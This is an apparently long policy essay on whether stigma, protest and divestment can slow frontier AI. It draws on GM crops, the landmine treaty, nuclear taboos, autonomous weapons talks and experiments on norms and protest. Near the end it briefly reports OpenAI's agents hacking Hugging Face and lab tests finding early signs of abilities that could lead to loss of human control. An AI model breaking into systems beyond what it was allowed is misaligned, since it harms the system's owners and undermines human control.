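The European Union approved its last GM crop of the decade in 1998. In June 1999 five governments, including France and Italy, said they would block further approvals until there were new rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. The EU gave no more approvals until May 2004, when it allowed imports of a GM sweetcorn. It had stopped approvals without passing a ban, and the World Trade Organization later ruled that it had delayed its decisions unlawfully. By the time of the ruling, strict labelling rules had replaced the standstill.

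Farmers in the Americas kept planting GM crops. In the United States, GM varieties made up 54% of the soya crop in 2000 and 85% in 2004. Brazil did not allow GM soya at first, but its farmers smuggled in seed from Argentina and planted so much that the government legalised the harvest in 2003.

Europe's opposition has lasted. Farmers there still grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its crop-engineering business to North Carolina because too few Europeans accepted the technology. European disapproval also affected poorer countries. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American GM maize, partly because its government feared harm to exports to Europe.

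European shoppers could easily reject GM food because the first GM crops saved farmers money on weeds and insects but were no better for shoppers than ordinary crops. European farmers lost something, but not enough to change government policy. Europeans made exceptions where GM crops were harder to replace. Europe imports huge amounts of soya for animal feed, most of it GM, and sellers don't have to disclose this on meat labels. American shoppers had similarly rejected CFC spray cans but kept buying refrigerators that contained CFCs.

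Gene editing is testing an old stigma in plants as well as in embryos. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules. Editing makes small changes to a plant's own genes, and its supporters have worked hard to keep people from thinking of it as genetic modification.

### The landmine treaty

Anti-personnel mines cost a few dollars each and can guard a border without soldiers, but they kill farmers and children long after a war is over. In 1992 six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. United Nations talks had achieved little because every country had to agree, including those that used mines most. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, decided to bypass the talks. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), he ended a conference in Ottawa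 by inviting governments to return in fourteen months and sign a complete ban. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it.

Members have since destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. The treaty's influence on countries that refused to join is harder to judge. The United States, which refused to join, stopped exporting mines in 1992 and hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War. Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's research arm, says that when the United States decided to send mines to Ukraine in 2024, it broke a 32-year export moratorium and undermined "the global stigma against these weapons". But American forces also had little use for mines in the wars they fought after 1991, and had other weapons.

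Russia used landmines in Chechnya, and India and Pakistan laid enormous numbers along their border in 2001 and 2002. Global Rift is therefore too generous in writing that even the major countries outside the treaty largely avoided using mines for years.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, five members left the treaty: Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in December 2025, and Finland and Poland early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five are near Russia, which never joined and has used mines on a vast scale in Ukraine. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty. In 2025 the Trump administration also dropped American limits on using mines.

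Ukraine could not leave the treaty, because a country cannot withdraw while it is at war. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the rules do not allow. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites evidence, including posts by Ukrainian military units, that people in Ukraine are making mines and that the armed forces are using them. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that mines and unexploded ammunition killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians.

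The treaty still has 162 members, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently. Norway, which borders Russia, decided to stay. Its foreign minister argued that weakening the treaty would reduce the stigma and make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines. So the stigma still influences some governments even when they feel threatened. But most of the countries that left had accepted giving up mines only while they did not expect to need them.

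The landmine treaty makes Cambodian farmers safer each time Cambodia clears a field, even though the leading military powers have not joined. A limit on superintelligence would not protect the countries that joined in the same way if one company's system elsewhere could endanger everyone.

### Stigma against using the bomb and against owning it

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Tannenwald credits much of this to a taboo, and some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented it. At a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would have to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons. The United States was fighting in Korea, and they regarded the bomb as a weapon the country had paid for and should be able to use. The United States did not use it in Korea or later in Vietnam, even though it lost the Vietnam War.

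The taboo may be weaker among ordinary people than Tannenwald's account suggests. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran. Almost 60% approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Approving a strike in a survey is easier than ordering one, so the result does not prove that a president would do so. But it does suggest that nuclear restraint depends on leaders and military officers as well as on public feeling.

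Campaigners have also tried to make owning nuclear weapons shameful, and modelled their effort on the landmine campaign. In 2014 Austria promised to work to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons, and more than 100 governments endorsed its pledge. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. It took effect in 2021, and more than 70 countries had joined by 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries has joined, nor has any NATO member.

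The supporters did not expect those countries to join soon. They hoped that a ban would make nuclear weapons disreputable, and that banks and allied governments would then put pressure on the countries that had them. This worked in some places. In 2018 ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, said it would sell its shares in companies that made nuclear weapons. But several European fund managers relaxed their rules on weapons after Russia invaded Ukraine, when people began to see arms makers more as protectors.

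Tegmark had proposed a similar campaign ten years before his statement on superintelligence. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (Tegmark, 2015) argued that no country could justify having more than 200 nuclear weapons. That many could destroy an enemy's 200 largest cities, so more would hardly improve deterrence, but a war fought with larger arsenals might put enough smoke into the atmosphere to ruin harvests around the world. He therefore wanted people to stigmatise all work on replacing or modernising nuclear weapons, and any person or company that did it. His model was the stigma against smoking. The share of Americans who smoked had fallen from 45% in the 1950s to below 18%, although smoking stayed legal. He suggested that readers ask their pension funds not to invest in nuclear weapons.

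The idea soon had a local success when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted in 2016 to keep its $1 billion pension fund out of companies that make nuclear weapons. National governments were less responsive. The warhead estimates below come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The spending forecasts come from the Congressional Budget Office and are not adjusted for inflation.

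| | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads worldwide, including retired ones | about 15,850 | about 12,240 |
| China's warheads | about 260 | about 600 |
| Planned American spending on nuclear forces over ten years | $348 billion | $946 billion |

The worldwide total of nuclear warheads fell mostly because the United States and Russia were dismantling warheads they had already retired. All nine nuclear powers are modernising their weapons, which is what Tegmark wanted to stigmatise. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

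The campaign against smoking was a poor model for campaigns against weapons makers. Each smoker who quits makes cigarettes slightly less profitable, and governments helped by taxing tobacco and banning smoking indoors. A missile maker's main customer is a government, which pays with taxes and buys missiles even if they are unpopular. If a pension fund sells its shares in the company, another investor buys them. Frontier AI companies fall between the two. They sell to millions of people who could stop buying, but they also sell to governments, and might come to depend on them more if the public turned away.

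### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Autonomous weapons find, choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. The campaign against them began before armies had many of them. In April 2013 a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and the next year countries began discussing these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. In 2015 Tegmark's institute published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it.

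The campaigners had reason to think an early ban was possible, because in 1995 governments in the same Geneva forum had banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. However, few generals thought blinding lasers would win a war. Autonomous weapons became more useful as the talks went on. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that connect a drone to its pilot, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has a large advantage.

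Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons, and in December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on them by 166 votes to 3. But in Geneva, all 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons must agree before negotiating a treaty, and in November 2026 they failed to agree. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed spending five more years on optional guidelines. In *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, and that the Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before.

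As a compromise, negotiators at the UN arms conference agreed to have a group of government experts draft an "international instrument" on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) notes that, by the campaign's count, 98 countries supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. One campaigner told NPR the result was a "nothing burger", while the Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called it a "significant step forward".

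After thirteen years, the campaign has support from about half the world's governments but no treaty. It has reached the lowest rung on the ladder of interventions described earlier. Its supporters could negotiate their own treaty outside the Geneva talks, as Axworthy did for landmines. Such a treaty might discourage some countries from buying these weapons, but the United States and Russia would presumably stay out and continue to develop them.

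The companies have also become less reluctant to work on weapons. After its employees protested in 2018, Google promised not to design AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025, and its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments protect national security. They appealed to rivalry with other countries to justify work that Google had recently treated as shameful.

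### Restraint that nobody records

Stigma may work more often than these defeats suggest, because some technologies never get far enough to need a treaty, and their absence is easy to overlook. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022), who founded AI Impacts, listed several valuable technologies that people had slowed for reasons of safety or ethics. One that few people would think of is a vaccine against strep A, a common bacterium. American regulators banned human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

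AI Impacts has studied two other cases. The first is solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. The group estimated that it could bring benefits worth at least $1 trillion a year for no more than $10 billion, yet scientists and activists have blocked even small experiments. The second is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval.

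Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, drew several lessons from these cases and from nuclear power. He thinks social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when they support enforceable rules. For example, a drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would be fined, and doctors would also refuse to deal with it. Regulators are cautious because people blame them when something they approved goes wrong but seldom thank them when it goes well.

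Scientists have most influence while a field is young and small. For years, climate scientists rarely wrote about solar geoengineering. Then in 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate who had studied the ozone layer, published an article on it, and within two years the number of papers had increased more than twentyfold. A taboo is fragile if one respected person can break it, but the same kind of influence might allow a few respected people to create one.

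Korzekwa also found that limiting the use of a technology can slow its development. The cost of making something usually falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles, because manufacturers get better with practice. Nuclear plants followed this pattern until about 1970. As utilities built fewer of them, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and nuclear power stayed too expensive to compete. Stigma that only delays a technology may therefore have lasting effects. This might apply less to AI, since a company could make its models more dangerous without selling them to anyone.

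Korzekwa's greatest doubt was whether those who gave up these technologies had much to gain from them. Nuclear power would have prevented thousands of deaths from air pollution, but utilities could not charge people for that benefit. If most of a technology's benefits go to the public, the companies that give it up lose much less than society does. He expected companies to profit more easily from AI, which makes his cases less encouraging for the campaigners than the trillion-dollar estimates suggest.

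The project also has the problem described at the start of this section, because its researchers look for cases in which people resisted a technology. Such cases can help them understand how restraint happens, but not how often. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, thinks people underestimate how common restraint is far more often than they overestimate it. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he argues that people have delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of promising technologies that others had thought inevitable. Researchers probably undercount these technologies, because those that nobody used are hard to study. A cancelled project leaves few records, the reasons for cancelling it may be secret, and people can easily assume later that it would have failed anyway.

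To apply his argument to the invented example, suppose that, besides the 40 public campaigns, scientists or investors quietly dropped ten more technologies because they disapproved of them. Counting those ten as successes would raise the true rate from 20% (8 in 40) to 36% (18 in 50), which is still far below the 70% that people would guess from the famous cases.

Maas has collected about 160 possible examples of restraint, but says that many need much more study. Some may not be restraint. Early electric cars, for instance, may have lost to petrol cars simply because their batteries were poor. Nobody has made an equally long list of technologies that went ahead despite strong disapproval, and without one there is no way to calculate a real success rate.

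## What studies of protest and shaming have measured

Social scientists have tested parts of the argument about stigma, using experiments or chance differences in weather that worked almost like experiments. They can't test a whole historical case, such as whether the superpowers would have signed a treaty in 1963 without the petitions against fallout. They have good causal evidence that people change their behaviour when they learn what others think, and that some protests change votes. The evidence that disapproval leaves companies short of money, or leads to a particular law, is much weaker. Almost none of the research concerns a technology race between countries.

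### How large a minority has to be

Finnemore and Sikkink generalised from history when they estimated that norms cascade once about a third of states have adopted them. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point in an experiment. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, everyone met a random partner, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

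In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the members, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others switched. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A quarter was enough because people judged by roughly their last dozen meetings. Someone who met several confederates in a row might switch to the new name, then meet people who still used the old one and switch back. With more confederates, people who had temporarily switched began to meet each other, which gave them a reason to keep using the new name.

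Centola and colleagues warn that the 25% figure is not universal. Their participants had no reason to prefer either name and only wanted to match their partners, whereas an AI engineer who opposes the race may lose a salary and friends. The confederates also never wavered, so the equivalent in an AI laboratory with 4,000 employees would be 1,000 people who kept objecting whatever their colleagues said.

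### Learning what the neighbours think

Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied a question with more at stake for the people involved. Husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly make the final decision on whether their wives take a job. The researchers gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% said that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters of the men underestimated how many others in their session had said so.

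The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure. Each man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Several months later, the researchers phoned to ask what the wives had done. In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a day's work at home and better-paid work outside it. Before making the offer, the company told some of the women, chosen at random, that 82% of young married men in a national survey approved of women working outside the home.

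| Outcome | Not told the true figure | Told the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Husband chose the job app | 23% | 32% |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home three to five months later | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Woman in the second experiment chose the outside job | 18% | 33% |
| Woman in the second experiment turned up for it | 15% | 26% |

The first experiment was too small to show whether more wives ended up working. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students in Riyadh, who also underestimated support for women working. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how a mother's job affects her family, so people may misjudge one opinion but not a closely related one.

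This is the best evidence for the campaigners' emphasis on common knowledge, and for Tegmark's idea of collecting private promises to sign. But the researchers weakened a stigma that people had overestimated, while the campaigners want to strengthen one. The information also had no effect on sign-ups among men who had not underestimated their neighbours. People who rarely discussed the subject accounted for most of the misjudgement. If engineers at an AI company already argue with each other about extinction, telling them what their colleagues think may change very little.

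A law can also change what people believe about each other. The psychologists Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015. After the ruling, people thought that other Americans had become more supportive, although their own opinions had not changed. This is consistent with a law coming first and stigma following. But because this was a before-and-after comparison and people already knew that opinion was moving in that direction, the ruling may not have caused the change.

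### Rain on the Tea Party

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because places with big protests differ in other ways from places with small ones. People angry with the government will march and vote against it even if the march persuades nobody.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used rain to get around this. On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, the conservative Tea Party movement held more than 500 rallies against government spending and taxes. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people came, with lower turnout where it rained. The weather that day was close to random once the researchers adjusted for how often it normally rains in each place, so they could compare what happened afterwards in wet and dry places.

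In the 2010 House elections, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in counties that had dry weather during the 2009 protests. The researchers divided this by the increase in protest attendance due to dry weather, about 0.083% of the population. In a county of 100,000 people, that means about 83 extra protesters in 2009 and 1,040 extra Republican votes in 2010, or between twelve and thirteen votes for each extra protester.

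That ratio is right only if the weather affected votes just by changing the size of the crowd. Sunshine might also have improved the speeches or made the crowd more enthusiastic. The researchers accept that the assumption could be wrong, but argue that the first rallies would still have mattered a great deal. They repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and none produced as large an overall effect.

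A year and a half later, people in dry districts were also about six percentage points more likely to support the movement strongly. The national average was 12%. Members of Congress voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts. Madestam and colleagues doubt that politicians were simply learning what voters wanted, because the weather on the day of a rally is unrelated to a district's opinions. They think people met at the rallies, formed local groups and kept working for the movement, which fits the higher attendance in the same places the following year.

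The campaign against racing can take encouragement from this evidence that a single day of protest can have lasting effects. But Tea Party supporters could turn their anger into power by voting Republican. A coalition that includes both Steve Bannon and Susan Rice has no party to vote for in the same way. It could reward individual candidates, but only if its members cared more about AI than about the issues that divide them.

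### Peaceful and violent protest

*Agenda Seeding* (Wasow, 2020) compared how US counties voted for president before and after nearby Black-led protests held between 1960 and 1972. Peaceful protests raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. In counties that were at least 90% white, protests in which protesters used violence lowered that share by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

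Wasow also used rainfall in the week after Martin Luther King's assassination in April 1968 to estimate the effect of violent protests. The results suggested that the protests lowered the Democratic vote share that November by between 5.6 and 7.9 points in mostly white counties. Rain earlier or later in April, when there were few protests, had no detectable effect. Ordinary comparisons between counties showed a much smaller drop of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Wasow then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without the violence, assuming that it had lowered the Democratic share by about two points where it occurred. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, beat Richard Nixon in about three-quarters of the simulations.

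News coverage seems to have carried the effect beyond the few people who saw a protest themselves. Organisers in the South often held marches in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. Peaceful protests helped predict front-page headlines and speeches in Congress about civil rights the next day. The share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as quickly.

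Coverage was most sympathetic when police or vigilantes attacked peaceful marchers. Campaigners against AI companies will rarely face such attacks, so they may find it harder to get the same attention without alienating people.

Ryan Enos and two colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot moved some voters to the left on ballot measures about schools. Enos also cautioned against applying Wasow's results to the present, because racial politics has changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent ones (quoted by Blei in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*). In *The Persistent Effect of U.S. Civil Rights Protests on Political Attitudes*, Mazumder (2018) used surveys of more than 150,000 people to argue that the civil rights protests changed attitudes for decades. Such a lasting effect is harder to prove, because places that had protests may already have differed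 from places that didn't.

Most protests probably achieve much less than these famous ones. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, examined nearly every American protest from 2017 to 2022 and identified 14 large waves, about issues such as guns, immigration, the environment and women's rights. They tracked internet activity, opinion surveys, election results and the work of legislators before and after each wave began, and compared places with more and less protest. People posted and searched much more, but almost nothing else they tracked changed.

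The exception was the wave of protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. Support for the Democratic Party rose, and legislators did more on racial issues. Gethin and Pons take this as a sign that disruptive protest has more effect than orderly demonstrations. One exception among 14 is weak evidence for that. Millions of people had also watched a video of the murder, so, as with the ozone hole and Fukushima, it is difficult to separate the effects of the movement from those of the event that set it off.

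Their results need not contradict those from the Tea Party. Madestam and colleagues studied the founding event of a movement that went on to build local organisations, while a typical wave of protest fades within weeks. *Do protests work?*, a review of only the most rigorous studies, put the chance that protests work in some settings at 90% but found it unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. A campaign choosing its next tactic would do better to assume that its protest will turn out like the other thirteen.

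### From public opinion to law

Even if a campaign wins over the public, the government may not act. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known case for pessimism in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used surveys about 1,779 proposed policies from 1981 to 2002, and records of whether the government adopted each within four years, to estimate how much the opinions of average citizens, affluent citizens and organised interest groups each influenced the outcome. On a scale where 1 would be a very large effect, the estimated effect was 0.76 for affluent citizens, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for average citizens, which is indistinguishable from zero.

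Average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. Their support for the policies had a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, used simulations to argue that the method could badly underestimate the influence of average citizens when opinions overlap this much. In a separate exchange with another critic, the political scientist Peter Enns, Gilens (2015) argued in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that ordinary people often get the policies they want because richer people want them too, without having caused the decision themselves. Enns (2015) replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* that treating middle-income and affluent people equally on the policies in dispute would have changed only about 20 outcomes.

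Gilens had tried to solve the problem of overlap by looking only at policies on which rich and poor disagreed. In May 2026, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) showed that this can hide the influence of the poor. A reader of the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post about the article, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (2026), illustrated this with a simple made-up example in which officials give both groups equal weight.

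| Policy | Poor in favour | Rich in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| D | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a researcher drops A and D because rich and poor people agree on them, the two remaining policies have the same chance of adoption. Support among poor people then seems to make no difference, whether it is 30% or 70%, even though officials listen to them as much as to the rich.

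In the real data, policies that the affluent liked more than the poor did were also more likely to pass at any given level of support, which made the affluent look influential and the poor powerless. Enns concluded that the data cannot separate the influence of different income groups. He also found that policy followed the opinion of the public as a whole at least as closely as it followed the positions of business groups.

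This removes one reason to think that a campaign to change public opinion is pointless. It does not show that opinion causes policy, since politicians also campaign to win public support for what they plan to do, as Kennedy did for the test ban. Business groups still had substantial influence. Gilens's "affluent" Americans were near the 90th percentile of income, which in 2022 meant a family earning about $155,000, such as two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. Gelman suspected that political influence rises steeply above that level, and Enns agreed that the surveys contain no information about the very rich. Billionaires and some of the world's largest companies have the most to lose from a limit on frontier AI.

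Governments also tend to keep existing policy even when most people want change. Gilens and Page found that when 80% of Americans supported a new policy, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time. In a Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of respondents said that nobody should build superintelligence yet. That level of support would not guarantee a law, even if all of them cared deeply about the issue.

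### What divestment costs a company

Miller expected stigma to drive investors away. *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury, 2013), an Oxford study, looked at whether this had happened to other industries. It compared the campaign against oil and coal companies with earlier ones against tobacco, apartheid in South Africa, arms, gambling and pornography. According to Mongabay's *divestment campaign could cause considerable damage to fossil fuel industry* (2013), the researchers concluded that such campaigns hardly affect share prices directly, but that the damage to a company's reputation can be much more expensive. Caldecott said that campaigners had won restrictive legislation in every case the researchers reviewed.

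Selection bias may explain much of that perfect record, because the researchers compared a few famous campaigns. Governments also had their own reasons to restrict tobacco and gambling, and would probably have done so even if no pension fund had sold its shares.

The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen later tested the direct effect more carefully. When an ethical investor sells shares, the buyer wants a slightly higher return for holding more of one industry than they otherwise would. This raises the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer to raise money. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) explains that the size of the increase depends on how much money ethical investors control, how much of the economy they shun, and how closely the shunned shares move with the rest of the market. If they move closely with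 it, the buyers take on little extra risk and need little extra return.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies* reports Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate that divestment raises a company's cost of capital by less than 0.01 percentage points. Using an industry group's generous figure for the amount of ethical investment, they got 0.08 points, or $8 million a year for a company that raises $10 billion. Their own paper, *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), also found no detectable effect on companies' cost of capital when they joined or left a leading American index of responsible firms. They advise ethical investors to buy shares and use their votes instead of divesting.

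Their formula might give a different result for AI. Companies that depend on AI make up a large part of the American stock market, so if enough investors shunned them all, the remaining buyers would have to hold far more AI shares than they wanted. A company selling shares for the first time also needs new money, while an oil company can often pay for new wells from its profits. But the effect would depend on very large investors refusing to buy, and their clients would miss out on large gains if AI shares rose.

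### What shame costs an employer

Disreputable employers seem to pay more. In the 1990s the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell University students who were about to graduate to imagine two jobs writing advertisements, one for the American Cancer Society and one for Camel cigarettes. Nearly nine in ten preferred the charity at equal pay, and on average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to work for Camel. These were answers to a hypothetical question, and some students might have accepted much less from a real recruiter.

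Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber have stronger evidence in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020). Using labour-market records, they found that work people considered immoral tended to pay better. They then created a small labour market in a laboratory and varied whether a job involved doing harm. The harmful jobs again paid more, and the participants who minded least about acting immorally were the most likely to take them.

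The result supports both sides of the argument about stigma. Miller is right that shame makes workers more expensive, though $24,000 is a small sum for a company that pays some researchers millions. Micah's worry that the conscientious people would leave first also looks justified, at least in a laboratory where nobody had years of training or close colleagues to consider.

### When tactics backfire

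Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how the public reacts to extreme protest in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, participants learned about protesters who used either moderate methods or more extreme ones, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. The causes included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Extreme methods reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five. Participants saw the extreme actions as immoral and identified less with the protesters. These effects held largely regardless of participants' politics.

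A movement may still benefit from its more extreme members. The radical flank effect is the influence, helpful or harmful, of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested it in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two experiments on animal rights and climate change with 2,772 participants. People supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison. Reading about a group with radical demands but moderate tactics did not have this effect.

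The two papers are compatible, since the first measures support for the people who behave badly and the second measures support for their better-behaved allies. The second result depends on the public being able to tell the groups apart. Participants in an experiment read a clear description of each group, but television viewers may see them all as "AI protesters".

Outside the laboratory, Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days in November 2022. Support for the more moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose most among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. A critic in the discussion of *Protest movements*, an earlier report from the research group Social Change Lab, had objected to surveys of this kind because people may give the answers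 they think the researchers want. That could matter here because the increase was only 2.6 points.

Neither set of experiments tested what Miller recommends. Calling AI developers evil goes further than making a radical demand, but it isn't an extreme tactic in Feinberg's sense because it doesn't involve actions such as blocking roads. It might repel people as vandalism does, or it might make Tegmark's petition look reasonable. A researcher could find out fairly easily by showing people the same argument for regulation with and without the condemnation. Testing the effect on AI developers themselves would be harder, because there are few of them and they would probably guess the purpose.

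### Rivalry between countries

Most of these studies compare people or places within one country, and nobody in them had to worry that a foreign rival would benefit if they changed their behavior. For example, a member of Congress who voted more conservatively after a Tea Party rally did not expect China to gain from it, and the Saudi husbands did not risk falling behind men in another country.

The rivalry with the Soviet Union may even have helped the civil rights movement, whereas the AI race gives officials a reason to refuse what protesters ask. The legal historian Mary Dudziak has shown that American officials worried about how segregation looked to newly independent countries in Africa and Asia. Both superpowers wanted those countries' support, so American officials had a reason to do what the civil rights protesters asked.

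Researchers cannot easily fill this gap with better methods. A study like the one on the Tea Party needs hundreds of counties, and there are only two leading AI powers. Researchers could ask voters or officials whether they would still support a limit on AI if China ignored it, but people's answers about a hypothetical crisis are a poor guide to their decisions in a real one. The nuclear test ban is a single case, but it remains better evidence for this step of the argument than any experiment.

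## How frontier AI resembles and differs from the restricted technologies

The nuclear test ban is the best precedent for a binding limit between rival powers, but in 1963 neither government had to give up anything its companies could sell. The table compares frontier AI in late 2026 with four earlier technologies at the time governments restricted them.

| Feature | Frontier AI | Nuclear tests | Biological weapons | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Human cloning |
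|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic value | Very high | Almost none | None | High, but replaceable | Low |
| Military value | High and rising | High | Low for nuclear powers | Little | None |
| Substitutes | Disputed | Underground tests | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Ready for sprays, later for refrigerators | Other fertility treatments |
| Visible harm | Some, but no catastrophe | Fallout in milk and teeth | Little that the public saw | Ozone hole | Failed animal experiments |
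| Ease of definition | Hard | Easy | Moderate | Easy | Easy for babies, disputed for embryos |
| Ease of verification | Disputed | Easy above ground, hard below | Hard | Moderate | Hard |
| Leading actors | Four American companies and several Chinese ones | Four governments | A few governments | Fewer than six companies | A few scientists |
| Prestige or shame | Mostly prestige, but contested | Both | Shame | Shame for sprays, otherwise neither | Shame |

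Companies and armies both badly want frontier AI, which was not true of the technology in any of the four earlier cases. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, considers this the most important difference between AI and nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Even if rival governments settled their military competition over AI, companies would still race for customers. Armed forces would likewise push ahead if companies agreed to slow down. Dasdan rates AI on eight dimensions and finds it harder to control than those weapons on most of them. The ratings are one author's judgement, and Dasdan goes too far in claiming that every advance in civilian AI adds to military power, since a better customer-service chatbot is not much use to an army.

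Military leaders, however, want frontier AI. In January 2026 the US defense secretary ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first". Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, noticed that the order mentions "the AI arms race" only in passing, in a section on system architecture, as if nobody would question it.

AI has already caused some visible harm, such as the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a Shanghai laboratory tested five leading models and found early signs of abilities that could lead to a loss of human control. But nothing has yet frightened the public the way nuclear fallout did. Dasdan points out that governments restricted chemical and nuclear weapons after seeing armies use them. They may not get the chance to restrict superintelligence after seeing the harm it does,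 if its first failure is the catastrophe they wanted to prevent.

Dasdan also thinks AI has too many developers to coordinate easily, but that count includes universities, open-source programmers and companies that only use AI. Advocates of a limit count the few companies that can train a frontier model and the few that make the chips. The smaller count is the right one for a rule about training new models, and the larger count is the right one for a rule about copying or misusing existing ones.

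### What researchers learn from the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Their usual justification for the comparison is that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do harm on a global scale. The large differences they list include that AI is software, that it changes faster, and that private companies lead its development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. Governments also do not agree about the danger of AI the way they agreed about the bomb after Hiroshima.

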